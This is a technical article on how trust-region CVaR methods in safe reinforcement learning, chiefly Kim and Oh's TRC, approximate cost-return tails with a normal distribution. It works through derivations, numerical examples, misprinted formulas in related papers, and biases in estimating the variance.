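# The Gaussian approximation of cost-return tails in trust-region CVaR safe reinforcement learning

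## Cost returns, tail averages and small policy updates

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot controller acts and collects reward, and a training algorithm adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more. Safe reinforcement learning also limits a second signal, the cost, which records undesirable events such as driving into a hazard zone. Most methods limit the average cost over all episodes. A smaller group limits the average cost over only the worst episodes, known in finance as the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

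CVaR is awkward to compute during training, so some methods treat the total cost of an episode as normally distributed. The tail of a normal (Gaussian) distribution depends only on its mean and variance. Kim and Oh (2022) developed Trust Region CVaR (TRC), the leading method of this kind that updates the agent in small, bounded steps, and tested it on simulated robots and a real one. If an agent incurs little or no cost in most episodes but a very high cost in a few, its costs don't follow a normal distribution, and the computed tail can differ noticeably from the true one.

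### Costs, discounted and undiscounted

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent is in a state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and returns a reward and a nonnegative cost c_t. A policy π assigns to every state a probability distribution over actions. In current work, a neural network with parameters θ computes that distribution. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that respect the cost limit.

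There are two ways to add up the costs of an episode. The cost return discounts later costs:

C_π = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + γ³c₃ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, for example 0.99. The cost return is random because the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's responses all involve chance. The episode cost is the sum c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …, without discounting.

Algorithms mostly train on the discounted cost return, while evaluations mostly report the undiscounted episode cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe this split for Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks in which an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and they allow an episode cost of 25. The two sums can differ greatly. If an agent incurs a cost of 1 on each of 25 consecutive steps and no other cost, its episode cost is 25 regardless of when those steps occur.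 With γ = 0.99, its cost return is about 22 if they come at the start of the episode and about 0.001 if they come at the end of a 1,000-step episode.

The limits also differ in scale. Kim and Oh write theirs as d/(1 − γ), the cost return of an agent that incurs a cost of d at every step forever, so their d is closer to a limit on the cost per step than to a limit on the whole episode.

### What a limit on the mean leaves open

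In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, policy A has a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is below the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes average 100, four times the budget.

Trained agents can show the same pattern. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm explained below, on the navigation task PointGoal1. The mean episode cost over three training runs was 19, while the average over the worst tenth of episodes was 139.

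Training on the mean cost does not favor policies with milder worst episodes. Many safe-learning algorithms are Lagrangian, which means they subtract a penalty proportional to the cost from the reward, and raise or lower the penalty according to how far the mean cost is above or below the limit. Two policies with equal mean costs therefore produce the same adjustment, however bad their worst episodes are. Kim and Oh motivate TRC with a similar comparison between two policies whose cost returns are normally distributed with the same mean. If the environment fails above some high level of cost, the policy with the larger variance fails more often, but a limit on the mean does not distinguish between them.

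### Value at risk and CVaR

To put a limit on the tail, one first has to say where it begins. Let X be a random cost and F its distribution function, so that F(x) is the probability that X is at most x. The quantile function F⁻¹(u) gives the smallest x for which F(x) is at least u. The value at risk at tail mass α is the quantile at which the worst fraction α begins:

VaR_α(X) = F⁻¹(1 − α)

CVaR is the average of the quantiles from there upwards:

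CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) × ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

For policy A, the quantile function is 0 up to u = 0.9 and 100 beyond it. At α = 0.1 the integral covers only the part where the function is 100, so CVaR is 100. The value at risk at the same α is 0, because 90% of episodes cost 0, and it would still be 0 if the bad episodes cost 10,000 each. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call it a very serious shortcoming that value at risk gives no information about the size of losses beyond the threshold it marks. Value at risk is also unstable. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.09 raises policy A's value at risk from 0 to 100, while its CVaR stays at 100.

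Many papers, including Kim and Oh's, define CVaR more simply, as the expected cost given that the cost exceeds the value at risk. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions such as the normal, but they can differ when costs count violations, because those costs are discrete and many episodes can tie at the same value. At α = 0.125, the worst eighth of policy A's episodes consists of the 10% with cost 100 and another 2.5% with cost 0. The quantile integral gives (0.1 × 100 + 0.025 × 0)/0.125 = 80. The value at risk is 0, so the simpler definition gives 100, the expected cost given a cost above 0. If the condition is "0 or more" instead, the result is 10, the plain mean. At α = 0.05, the value at risk is 100 and no episode has a higher cost, so the simpler definition is undefined.

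Rockafellar and Uryasev resolve this by splitting the tied probability and counting only as much of it as needed to fill the tail fraction. The quantile integral does this automatically. The 2018 paper *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* gives a discrete distribution for which the simple formula's value moves in the wrong direction as the tail fraction grows.

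CVaR also has a second form, which Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derived for continuous losses and later extended to discrete ones:

CVaR_α(X) = the minimum over η of { η + E[max(X − η, 0)]/α }

Here E is the expected value and η is a trial threshold. For policy A at α = 0.125 and η between 0 and 100, the expression in braces is η + 0.8 × (100 − η) = 80 + 0.2η, which has its minimum at η = 0, where it is again 80. This form is useful because one can minimise it without first finding the value at risk, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

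The tail average is simple to estimate from a finite sample. Tetteh and Fleming run each trained policy for 100 episodes, sort the episode costs and average the ten largest. Because the average covers only the tail, it uses just ten of the 100 episodes.

Throughout, α means the tail mass, so α = 0.1 refers to the worst 10%. Kim and Oh, Tetteh and Fleming, and *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (2021) also use α this way. Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2002 article uses α for the confidence level, typically 0.95 or 0.99, and so does *Stabilized Maximum-Likelihood Iterative Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Structural CVaR* (2026), where the factor in front is therefore 1/(1 − α). In the 1999 manuscript, the confidence level is β and α is the loss threshold. Tangri and Calliess's *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses ε for the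 tail mass. A reader who takes policy A's "CVaR at 0.1" to mean confidence level 0.1 will average the worst 90% of episodes and get about 11 instead of 100.

### Trust regions and Constrained Policy Optimization

In each round of training, the algorithm runs the current policy, collects data, and uses the data to choose a slightly different policy. Because the data come from the old policy, they become less reliable for judging the new one as the two policies grow further apart. Trust-region methods therefore limit how much the policy can change in each round.

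The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of a policy update. For two distributions p and q over actions, it is the sum over actions a of p(a) × log(p(a)/q(a)). It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate. The trust region is the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current policy, averaged over the states it visits, is at most a small number δ. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) reached this form in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* by relaxing their own theory. The theory penalized the largest divergence in any state, and the coefficient it prescribed would have made the steps very small. They replaced the penalty with a hard cap and used the average divergence instead of the largest.

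Inside the region the algorithm has to predict how a candidate policy π′ will do. The tool for this is the advantage function. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the expected cost return after taking action a in state s and following the current policy from then on, minus the expected cost return from s under the current policy throughout. A positive value marks an action that costs more than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. If J_C(π) denotes the expected cost return of π, an exact identity holds:

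J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) × the average of A_C over the states and actions of π′

The average weights a visit at step t by γᵗ. Nobody has run π′, so the states it would visit are unknown. The surrogate, an estimate made from the old policy's data, uses the old policy's states instead. It corrects for the difference in actions with the importance ratio π′(a|s)/π(a|s), which gives an action more weight if the new policy would choose it more often than the old one.

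Suppose a robot brakes with probability 0.5 in every state, and a candidate policy raises this to 0.55. The importance ratio is 1.1 for braking and 0.9 for not braking. If braking has a cost advantage of −0.1 and not braking has one of +0.1, the reweighted average is 0.5 × 1.1 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.01. With γ = 0.99, the surrogate predicts that the expected cost return will fall by 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. The KL divergence between the two policies is about 0.005, which is within the trust-region limit of δ = 0.01.

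As Schulman and colleagues point out, a surrogate of this type has the same value and the same gradient as the true quantity at the current policy, which makes it accurate for small enough steps. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, put a number on the remaining error. Their algorithm, CPO for short, maximises the surrogate for reward, subject to the cost surrogate staying below the limit d and the policy staying in the trust region. They proved that the true expected cost return of the new policy then exceeds d by at most

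√(2δ) × γ × ε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. In the braking example ε is 0.01, and with δ = 0.01 the bound comes to about 14, against a predicted change of 1. So the guarantee is real but loose, and it gets looser as γ approaches 1.

A neural network has thousands of parameters or more, and solving even this problem exactly is impractical. CPO simplifies it once more. Let x be the change in the parameters θ. The reward surrogate becomes its linear approximation gᵀx, with g its gradient. The constraint becomes c + bᵀx ≤ 0, where c is the current expected cost return minus the limit and b is the gradient of the cost surrogate. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at x = 0, so its first non-zero term is quadratic, and the trust region becomes ½xᵀHx ≤ δ, with H the matrix of second derivatives. The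 update is then:

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

With a single constraint, this problem has an explicit solution. Because the approximations can be inaccurate, a line search then shortens the step until the sample estimates satisfy the original surrogate constraints. If no step in the region satisfies the cost limit, CPO leaves reward out of that update and moves in the direction −H⁻¹b, which lowers cost the most for a given divergence.

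In Achiam and colleagues' simulated locomotion tasks, CPO brought the constrained cost almost exactly to its limit, while a Lagrangian method with the same trust-region steps often overshot or overcorrected during training. Kim and Oh say they built on CPO because of this weakness in Lagrangian methods, whose multipliers oscillate.

### The tail of a policy that has not yet run

To limit CVaR in this framework, an algorithm needs the current CVaR, its gradient, and a prediction of it for any candidate policy in the trust region that the line search may check. CPO has the same three quantities for the mean.

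These are easy to derive for the mean because it is a sum of the expected costs at each time step, and the advantage function measures how a single action changes that sum. CVaR can't be split by time step in this way, because whether a collision at step 300 counts towards the worst tenth depends on everything else that happens in the episode.

One could instead reweight whole episodes, multiplying the importance ratios of all the steps in each. This gives unbiased estimates of a candidate's expected cost and of the expectation in the minimisation formula, although Tangri and Calliess write that the expected cost is impossible to calculate from the old policy's trajectories alone. The estimates are useless over long episodes, however. If the braking robot acts for 1,000 steps, the weights of its episodes average 1, but an episode in which it brakes exactly half the time has weight 1.1⁵⁰⁰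 × 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. A few unusual episodes carry nearly all the weight, so the effective sample is tiny, and estimating a tail uses only a tenth of it.

The gradient of CVaR at the current policy can be estimated from samples, but this estimate also uses only the worst episodes, and Tangri and Calliess regard the resulting constraint gradients as fragile. A gradient at one policy also does not bound the tail for other policies in the trust region. Kim and Oh state that a differentiable estimate of CVaR is needed for any policy within the trust region. They obtain one by assuming that the cost return is normally distributed, so they only need to predict its mean and variance.

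## The Gaussian formula and the two quantities it needs

TRC's constraint computes the CVaR of a normal cost return with mean μ and standard deviation σ as

CVaR_α = μ + k(α) × σ

The multiplier k(α) depends only on the tail mass.

### Deriving the multiplier

Under the Gaussian approximation, the cost return is X = μ + σZ, where Z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scaling a variable by a positive number and adding a constant does the same to its quantiles, and so to its CVaR, which is an average of tail quantiles. Therefore CVaR_α(X) = μ + σ × CVaR_α(Z), and the multiplier on σ is the tail average of Z.

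Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ its distribution function. The worst fraction α of Z lies above the threshold z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), and its average is

(1/α) × ∫ xφ(x) dx, with x running from z to infinity

The derivative of φ(x) is −xφ(x), so the integral equals φ(z). The density is symmetric around 0, which means that φ has the same value at Φ⁻¹(1 − α) and at Φ⁻¹(α). This gives

k(α) = φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

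At α = 0.1 the threshold is 1.282 and the density there is 0.1755. Dividing by 0.1 gives 1.755.

| Tail mass α | Threshold, in standard deviations above the mean | k(α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.150 | 1.647 |
| 0.1 | 1.282 | 1.755 |
| 0.05 | 1.645 | 2.063 |
| 0.01 | 2.326 | 2.665 |

At α = 1 the multiplier is 0, so the formula returns the mean. Going from the worst tenth to the worst hundredth raises the multiplier by only about half, because the tail of a normal distribution is thin.

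Kim and Oh trained TRC with α = 0.125. A footnote in their 2022 paper *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, which extends TRC to data from older policies, probably explains this unusual value. They advise users who want to stay under a limit with 95% probability to choose the α at which k(α) = Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645. The solution is about 0.1255. Since μ + 1.645σ is the 95th percentile of a normal distribution, a limit on the average of the worst eighth of cost returns also limits the 95th percentile.

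The two limits are the same only for normal costs. Policy A, which has a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest, has a CVaR of 80 at α = 0.125. It would meet a CVaR limit of 80, but its cost would still exceed 80 in 10% of episodes.

### From driving simulations to TRC

Kim and Oh took the assumption from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, in which Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) trained a simulated car to turn left across traffic and to merge onto a highway. Their critic, a network that predicts the future return after a given action in a given state, outputs a variance as well as the usual mean. They assume the return is normally distributed and train the policy to maximise its CVaR. Because they work with rewards, the bad tail is the lower one, and the formula has a minus sign in place of the plus. The policy receives α as an input, so a single network can produce cautious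 or bold driving.

In the turning task, Tang and colleagues raised the top speed of the other cars by 15 metres per second over its training value. The car had no collisions in 100 trials with α = 0.1, but collided in 21% of trials with α = 1. In the merging task with the same change, the car at α = 0.1 also had no collisions, but it completed only 5% of its merges. A smaller α therefore made the car more cautious. Neither result shows whether the computed CVaR was accurate, because any penalty on variance would also make the policy more cautious.

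Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to safety costs in *WCSAC* (Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic), a Lagrangian method whose penalty depends on a Gaussian CVaR of the cost return. One network estimates the mean and another estimates the variance. Kim and Oh then used the same formula as a trust-region constraint.

All three groups justify the assumption mainly by its convenience. Tang and colleagues need a CVaR at every update, for every state-action pair in the batch and for many values of α, and they consider sampling computationally impractical at that scale. Yang and colleagues make the same argument about long episodes. The closed form also gives Kim and Oh the differentiable estimate they need. Tang and colleagues also note that the normal is the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning that it adds the least information beyond a given mean and variance. That makes it a neutral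 choice but not a cautious one, since other distributions with the same mean and variance have a much worse tail.

Another argument for the Gaussian formula is that estimates of CVaR from samples can be noisy. Kim and Oh compared TRC with two methods that use such estimates, and they suspect that the variance of the estimates made training unstable. But both methods also use Lagrange multipliers, which Kim and Oh regard as a cause of instability too, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

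A calculation suggests that the Gaussian formula gains little precision at TRC's setting of α = 0.125. Suppose the cost return is normal and there are n complete, independent episodes. The Gaussian formula with the sample mean and standard deviation then has an error variance of about (1 + k²/2)σ²/n, which is 2.36σ²/n at this α. Averaging the worst eighth of the episodes has an error variance of about 3.18σ²/n. Taking the square root of the ratio of these variances shows that the sampled estimate's typical error is about 16% larger. At α = 0.01, the variance is 4.55σ²/n for the Gaussian formula and 21.05σ²/n for the sampled estimate, so the sampled estimate's typical error is about twice as large.

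The larger benefit is that networks can learn the mean and the variance from every transition in the data, including those from low-cost or unfinished episodes, because both quantities satisfy recursions that link one state to the next. The sampled tail average, by contrast, needs complete episodes.

### Misprints and changes of convention

Several papers in this line print the formula in a form that gives wrong numbers if a programmer copies it literally.

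In the off-policy paper, Kim and Oh define CVaR by the minimisation formula with 1/(1 − α) in front of the expectation, which makes α a confidence level. A few equations later, they divide by α in the closed form, which makes α the tail mass. Their experiments follow the second convention, since they say that CVaR becomes the plain expectation at α = 1. A reader who wants the worst eighth of outcomes and follows the definition would enter α = 0.875 in the closed form. The multiplier would then be 0.206/0.875 = 0.235, a seventh of the correct 1.647, and the constraint would hardly differ from a limit on the mean. The original TRC paper has a milder version of the same problem. It describes α as a level of the distribution function when it introduces CVaR, but treats α as tail mass in the equation that follows.

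*GIN* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses WCSAC to train a car in the driving simulator CARLA, and prints the multiplier as φ(Φ(α))/α, without the inverse on Φ. At α = 0.1 this gives 3.45. No distribution can have a CVaR 3.45 standard deviations above its mean at that α, because the largest possible multiplier is √((1 − α)/α), which is 3. At α = 1, where CVaR equals the mean and the multiplier should be 0, the misprinted formula gives 0.28.

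Tang and colleagues give the multiplier as φ(α)/Φ(α). This would be correct if α were the normal quantile of the tail fraction, but they define α as the tail fraction itself, the share of outcomes counted as worst. As printed, the expression equals the correct multiplier for a tail fraction of Φ(α), which lies between 0.5 and 0.84 when α is between 0 and 1. A user who asks for the worst 1% therefore gets roughly the multiplier for the worst half.

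| α | Correct k(α) | As Yoo and colleagues print it | As Tang and colleagues print it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.647 | 2.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 1.755 | 3.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 2.063 | 6.97 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 2.665 | 35.14 | 0.79 |

The misprints may not appear in the code, but they matter to anyone who reimplements a method from the text. One makes the agent far too cautious, and the other makes it not cautious enough. Yang and colleagues print the formula correctly, as do Kim and Oh in the TRC paper.

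### One state-action pair or all episodes

Tang and colleagues defend the normal distribution while conceding that it has a single peak and light tails. They argue that light tails are acceptable in their driving tasks because the worst outcome is a collision with a fixed penalty, so losses are never unbounded. They add that their normal distribution describes the return after a given action in a given state. The return from the state overall, which mixes several actions, could still have several peaks.

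This defence can fail even in Tang and colleagues' own turning task. Each of the other drivers randomly ignores the car or speeds up when it comes near, and the car can't observe which a driver will do. The same action in the same state can therefore end in a collision, with a reward of −50, or in a completed turn. Suppose that a collision has probability 0.1 and that a completed turn brings a reward of 40, which corresponds to about 26 steps. Ignoring discounting, the mean is 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 50 = 31 and the standard deviation is 90 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 27. The Gaussian formula gives an average of 31 − 1.755 × 27 = −16 for the worst tenth of outcomes, but the true value is −50. The formula is far off even though the loss is bounded and the distribution belongs to a single state-action pair. Tang and colleagues name heavy-tailed and mixture distributions as a possible extension.

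The proof of their policy-gradient theorem assumes that both the policy and the environment are deterministic, so the return after a given action is a fixed number with zero variance and a CVaR equal to its mean. The theorem therefore does not cover the random traffic in their experiments.

The part of the defence about single state-action pairs does not carry over to TRC at all, because TRC fits one normal distribution to all episodes together. Let V_C(s) be the expected cost return from state s, and let S_C(s) be the cost square value, the expected square of the cost return from s. Kim and Oh average both over the starting states s₀:

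J_C = E[V_C(s₀)] and J_S = E[S_C(s₀)]

They then treat the cost return as normal with mean J_C and variance J_S − J_C². To see what this variance contains, add and subtract E[V_C(s₀)²]:

J_S − J_C² = E[S_C(s₀) − V_C(s₀)²] + (E[V_C(s₀)²] − J_C²)

This is the law of total variance. The first term is the variance of the cost return for a given starting state, averaged over starting states. The second is the variance of the expected cost return across starting states. In TRC's simulated navigation tasks, each episode starts with eight hazards and a goal in random positions, so the second term includes the difference between easy and hard layouts.

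Suppose 90% of layouts are easy, with a normally distributed cost return of mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and 10% are hard, with mean 12 and standard deviation 1. The pooled mean is 3. The variance within layouts averages 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325, and the variance between layouts is 0.9 × 0.1 × 10² = 9. The pooled standard deviation is therefore √9.325 ≈ 3.05, and at α = 0.1 the Gaussian formula gives 3 + 1.755 × 3.05 ≈ 8.4. The worst tenth of episodes are almost exactly those with hard layouts, so their mean cost return is about 12. The cost return is exactly normal within each kind of layout, so the whole error comes from pooling them.

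A strong argument for pooling is that it targets the right quantity. A user who wants to limit the worst tenth of episodes wants the hard layouts to count in full. WCSAC's formal constraint applies to every state-action pair the agent visits, but its penalty weight responds to the average of the CVaRs over stored experience. In the layout example, the CVaR is 2.9 from an easy start and 13.8 from a hard one, and the average over starting states is 4.0. Although each of these values is exact, the average is only a third of the true CVaR over all episodes.

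In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) consider it valid to use stored states in place of true starting states when discounting is strong or episodes are very long, since every visited state can then serve as a starting point. They report that this also works well in practice when neither condition holds.

Another argument for the assumption is that the sum of many independent costs of similar size tends towards a normal distribution. Yang and colleagues rely on this for a toy game in which a spy carries out 100 missions, each with an independent random cost. But costs in a navigation task are rarely independent. The layout stays fixed for the whole episode, so a hard layout raises the cost at many steps, and adding more steps does not average out its effect.

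By 2022 Yang and colleagues had become more critical of the Gaussian version of their method. They call it coarse in many domains and warn that it may underestimate the tail, which could lead the agent to settle on an unsafe policy. They also note that it extracts only one extra number, the variance, from the agent's experience. Their article adds a version of WCSAC that learns the quantiles of the cost return.

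Yoo and colleagues say that when costs are rare, the variance falls and the Gaussian CVaR comes close to the mean, so they add further costs based on the predicted paths of nearby vehicles. The gap between the CVaR and the mean is small only in absolute terms. If a cost of 100 occurs in one episode out of 1,000, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 3.2, so at α = 0.1 the formula gives 5.6, more than 50 times the mean.

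### A recursion for the squared cost return

To use the formula, TRC has to estimate V_C and S_C. The first is an ordinary value function, which standard methods can learn. For the second, let c be the cost of the current step, s′ the next state and C′ the cost return from there. The cost return from the current state is C = c + γC′, and its square is

C² = c² + 2γcC′ + γ²C′²

Once s′ is known, the later costs no longer depend on c. The expected value of C′ is then V_C(s′), and that of C′² is S_C(s′). Taking expectations gives a Bellman recursion, an equation that links the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

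S_C(s) = E[c² + 2γc × V_C(s′) + γ² × S_C(s′)]

For example, suppose an agent incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.1 at every step, independently of everything else, and γ = 0.99. Every state has the same expected discounted cost, V_C = 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The recursion becomes S_C = 0.1 + 2 × 0.99 × 0.1 × 10 + 0.9801 × S_C, which gives S_C = 2.08/0.0199 = 104.5. The variance is 104.5 − 10² = 4.5 and the standard deviation is 2.13. At α = 0.125, the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 10 + 1.647 × 2.13 = 13.5.

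Tang et al. and Yang et al. use the matching recursion for the variance. The second moment is more practical for TRC because it can be averaged over starting states, while averaging the variances would leave out the differences between those states.

During training the algorithm does not know the expectation in the recursion. It sees one transition at a time and compares the two sides. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

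δ_t = c_t² + 2γc_t × V_C(s_{t+1}) + γ² × S_C(s_{t+1}) − S_C(s_t)

In Kim and Oh's printed definition the right-hand side has the time index t + k instead of t, a leftover from their derivation.

To predict the second moment of a new policy, TRC also needs the cost square advantage, the counterpart of the cost advantage for the squared cost return. The error δ_t already estimates this advantage, but it depends heavily on the networks being accurate for the next state. The algorithm can instead use the actual costs over k steps of the episode and the networks only at the end. This estimate depends less on the networks but is noisier.

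Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages over all these look-ahead lengths, giving the k-step estimate a weight of (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹ for some λ between 0 and 1. Kim and Oh show that lengthening the look-ahead from k to k + 1 steps adds γ²ᵏδ_{t+k} on average. The discount factor appears squared because a cost k steps ahead enters the cost return with weight γᵏ and its square with weight γ²ᵏ. The weighted average then simplifies to

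Â_t = δ_t + (γ²λ)δ_{t+1} + (γ²λ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The estimate for the square uses γ²λ in place of the γλ in the usual estimate for the mean. With γ = 0.99 and TRC's λ = 0.97, an error 50 steps ahead has a weight of 8% in the estimate for the square, compared with 13% for the mean.

The derivation requires the cost value V_C to be exact. Let G_k be the discounted cost of the first k steps. Written out in full, the extra step also adds the term

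2γᵏG_k × (c_{t+k} + γV_C(s_{t+k+1}) − V_C(s_{t+k}))

If V_C is exact, the bracket averages to zero and the term drops out, as in Kim and Oh's formula. If the cost network is inaccurate, the term remains and is largest in episodes that have already built up a high cost. Setting λ = 1 makes the mean rely entirely on actual costs after the first state, but it doesn't remove the problem for the square, because the product 2γc × V_C(s_{t+1}) still contains the network's prediction at every step.

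Kim and Oh tested λ = 0, 0.97 and 1 on a navigation task. Scores at λ = 1 were similar to those at λ = 0.97, but the agent violated the constraint more often. Scores were lowest at λ = 0. They attribute the λ = 1 result to noisy targets and the λ = 0 result to bias. They tested TRC as a whole, so the results don't show how much of either effect came from the squared costs.

### The loss for the square network

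A neural network learns S_C by fitting targets. Each target T is the network's current value for a state plus the advantage estimate from one observed trajectory. Kim and Oh minimise the average of

S + T − 2√(S × T) = (√S − √T)²

where S is the network's output. The form comes from Tang and colleagues, who measured the distance between two normal distributions with the 2-Wasserstein distance. In one dimension its square is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², and writing the second part in terms of variances gives the expression above. Yang and colleagues used it for variances too. Kim and Oh put second moments in their place. The square root of a second moment is not a standard deviation, so the expression is no longer a Wasserstein distance. It is still zero only when the output equals the target.

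The square roots bias the network's output downward when the targets are noisy. The loss is smallest when √S equals the average of √T, and squaring that average gives less than the average of T. If a state produces the targets 81 and 121 equally often, the correct output is 101. The roots are 9 and 11, which average 10, so the network learns to output 10², or 100.

With one-step targets (λ = 0), the bias reduces the estimated variance to zero. Suppose the network outputs S_C = V_C² in every state, which means zero variance. The target is then c² + 2γcV_C(s′) + γ²V_C(s′)², or (c + γV_C(s′))². Its square root is c + γV_C(s′), which averages to V_C(s), so fitting leaves the network's output unchanged however much the cost return varies. This is the only stable solution because each round of fitting multiplies any deviation in √S by at most γ.

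TRC's λ = 0.97 reduces the effect but does not remove it. For the agent with a 10% chance of a cost at each step, the network settles at about 102.1 instead of the correct 104.5. The variance is then 2.1 instead of 4.5, so the Gaussian formula gives 12.4 instead of 13.5. This agent's cost return is close to normal, so most of that shortfall comes from the loss and would remain even if the return were exactly normal.

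Whether the bias reaches TRC's constraint depends on how J_S is computed. If J_S is the average of the network's outputs over starting states, as in Kim and Oh's definition, the bias enters directly. J_S can also be computed from observed costs, by averaging c² + 2γc × V_C(s′) over the data with a weight of γ²ᵗ at step t and dividing by 1 − γ². The square network then affects only the advantage estimates. In the off-policy version, Kim and Oh use this second method and train the square network with the ordinary mean squared error, which is smallest at the average of T and so avoids the bias.

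### When the variance comes out negative

Neither a true variance nor the sample variance of a single list of cost returns can be negative, because each is an average of squared deviations. But TRC estimates J_S and J_C separately and then subtracts J_C² from J_S. Its training doesn't force J_S to be at least J_C², so the resulting variance estimate can be negative.

Small estimation errors can distort the Gaussian CVaR or leave it undefined. For the agent in the example, the variance J_S − J_C² is 104.5 − 100 = 4.5. If J_S is correct but the estimate of J_C is 2% too high, the computed variance falls to 0.5 and the Gaussian CVaR at α = 0.125 falls from 13.5 to 11.3, so overestimating the mean lowers the computed risk. If the estimate of J_C is 2% too low, the variance rises to 8.5 and the CVaR to 14.6. If it is more than 2.3% too high, the variance is negative and the formula has no real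 value.

The method based on observed costs has the same weakness, because its J_C depends only on the costs but its J_S also depends on the cost network through V_C(s′). If that network outputs 9.5 instead of 10, J_S drops to 1.981/0.0199 = 99.5, which is below J_C² = 100.

If J_S is correct, the estimated variance turns negative once J_C overestimates the mean by a relative error of more than √(1 + v²) − 1, where v is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). For the agent in the example, v is 0.21, so an overestimate of about 2.2% is enough. For policy A, v is 3, and the estimate would have to be more than three times the true mean. The subtraction is therefore most sensitive to errors in J_C when costs vary little relative to their mean, which is also when a normal distribution is most plausible.

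Kim and Oh's description of TRC contains no rule for a negative variance, so an implementer has to add one. Replacing negative values with zero turns the constraint into a limit on the mean, just when the estimates are least reliable. Replacing them with a small positive number keeps the formula defined, but the gradient of the constraint can become very large for variances slightly above that number, because the derivative of √x is 1/(2√x).

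Learning the variance directly, as Tang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues do, moves the subtraction into the training target. For one transition that target is

(c + γQ′)² + γ² × Var′ − Q²

where Q is the predicted mean for the current state-action pair, and Q′ and Var′ are the predicted mean and variance for the next one. Suppose the example agent incurs no cost on a step and its critic predicts Q = 10.2, Q′ = 10 and Var′ = 4.5. The target is 98.0 + 4.4 − 104.0 = −1.6, and the loss contains its square root. TRC's targets for the second moment avoid this, because all their terms are nonnegative as long as the predicted costs are. But TRC has to repeat the subtraction for every candidate policy in its line search, with predicted moments in place of measured ones.

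## Bounding the change in mean and variance during an update

TRC predicts the mean cost return of a candidate policy with the same surrogate as CPO. Kim and Oh built a new surrogate for the second moment and derived a bound on its error.

### Discounting twice

Because the squared cost return discounts by γ²ᵗ instead of γᵗ, Kim and Oh weight states for the second moment by the doubly discounted state distribution

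d₂(s) = (1 − γ²) × Σ γ²ᵗ × P(s_t = s)

The sum runs over all time steps, and the factor 1 − γ² makes the weights add up to 1. With γ = 0.99, the first 35 steps carry half the weight under d₂, compared with the first 69 under the ordinary discounted distribution.

The two surrogates have the same form:

Ĵ_C(π′) = J_C(π) + (1/(1 − γ)) × the average of ratio × A_C

Ĵ_S(π′) = J_S(π) + (1/(1 − γ²)) × the average of ratio × A_S

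The ratio is π′(a|s)/π(a|s), and A_S is the cost square advantage. The first average weights the old policy's states by the ordinary distribution and the second by d₂, so both can be estimated from the old policy's data. TRC puts Ĵ_C and Ĵ_S into the Gaussian formula to predict the new policy's CVaR.

### What the surrogate for the square leaves out

The surrogate for the mean has a single source of error, which is that it uses the old policy's states. The surrogate for the second moment has another. A corollary in Kim and Oh's appendix leads to an exact expression for the change:

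J_S(π′) − J_S(π) = (1/(1 − γ²)) × the average of { A_S(s, a) + 2γc × (V′_C(s′) − V_C(s′)) }

Here V′_C is the cost value under the new policy, and the average is over the states and actions of the new policy. The second term in the braces arises because the squared cost return contains products of present and later costs, and the new policy changes the later ones. The surrogate omits this term.

The omission matters even for tiny updates, because the omitted term and the predicted change both shrink in proportion to the step size. The error from using old states shrinks faster, with the square of the step size. Because of the omission, Ĵ_S has the right value at the current policy but, in general, the wrong gradient.

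The agent in the earlier example incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.1 at every step, with γ = 0.99. An update can move that probability to 0.09 or 0.11, with a KL divergence of at most about 0.0006 in either case.

| Policy | J_C | J_S | Variance | Gaussian formula at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, probability 0.10 | 10 | 104.5 | 4.5 | 13.7 |
| Probability 0.09, true | 9 | 85.1 | 4.1 | 12.6 |
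| Probability 0.09, surrogates | 9 | 94.1 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| Probability 0.11, true | 11 | 125.9 | 4.9 | 14.9 |
| Probability 0.11, surrogates | 11 | 115.0 | −6.0 | undefined |

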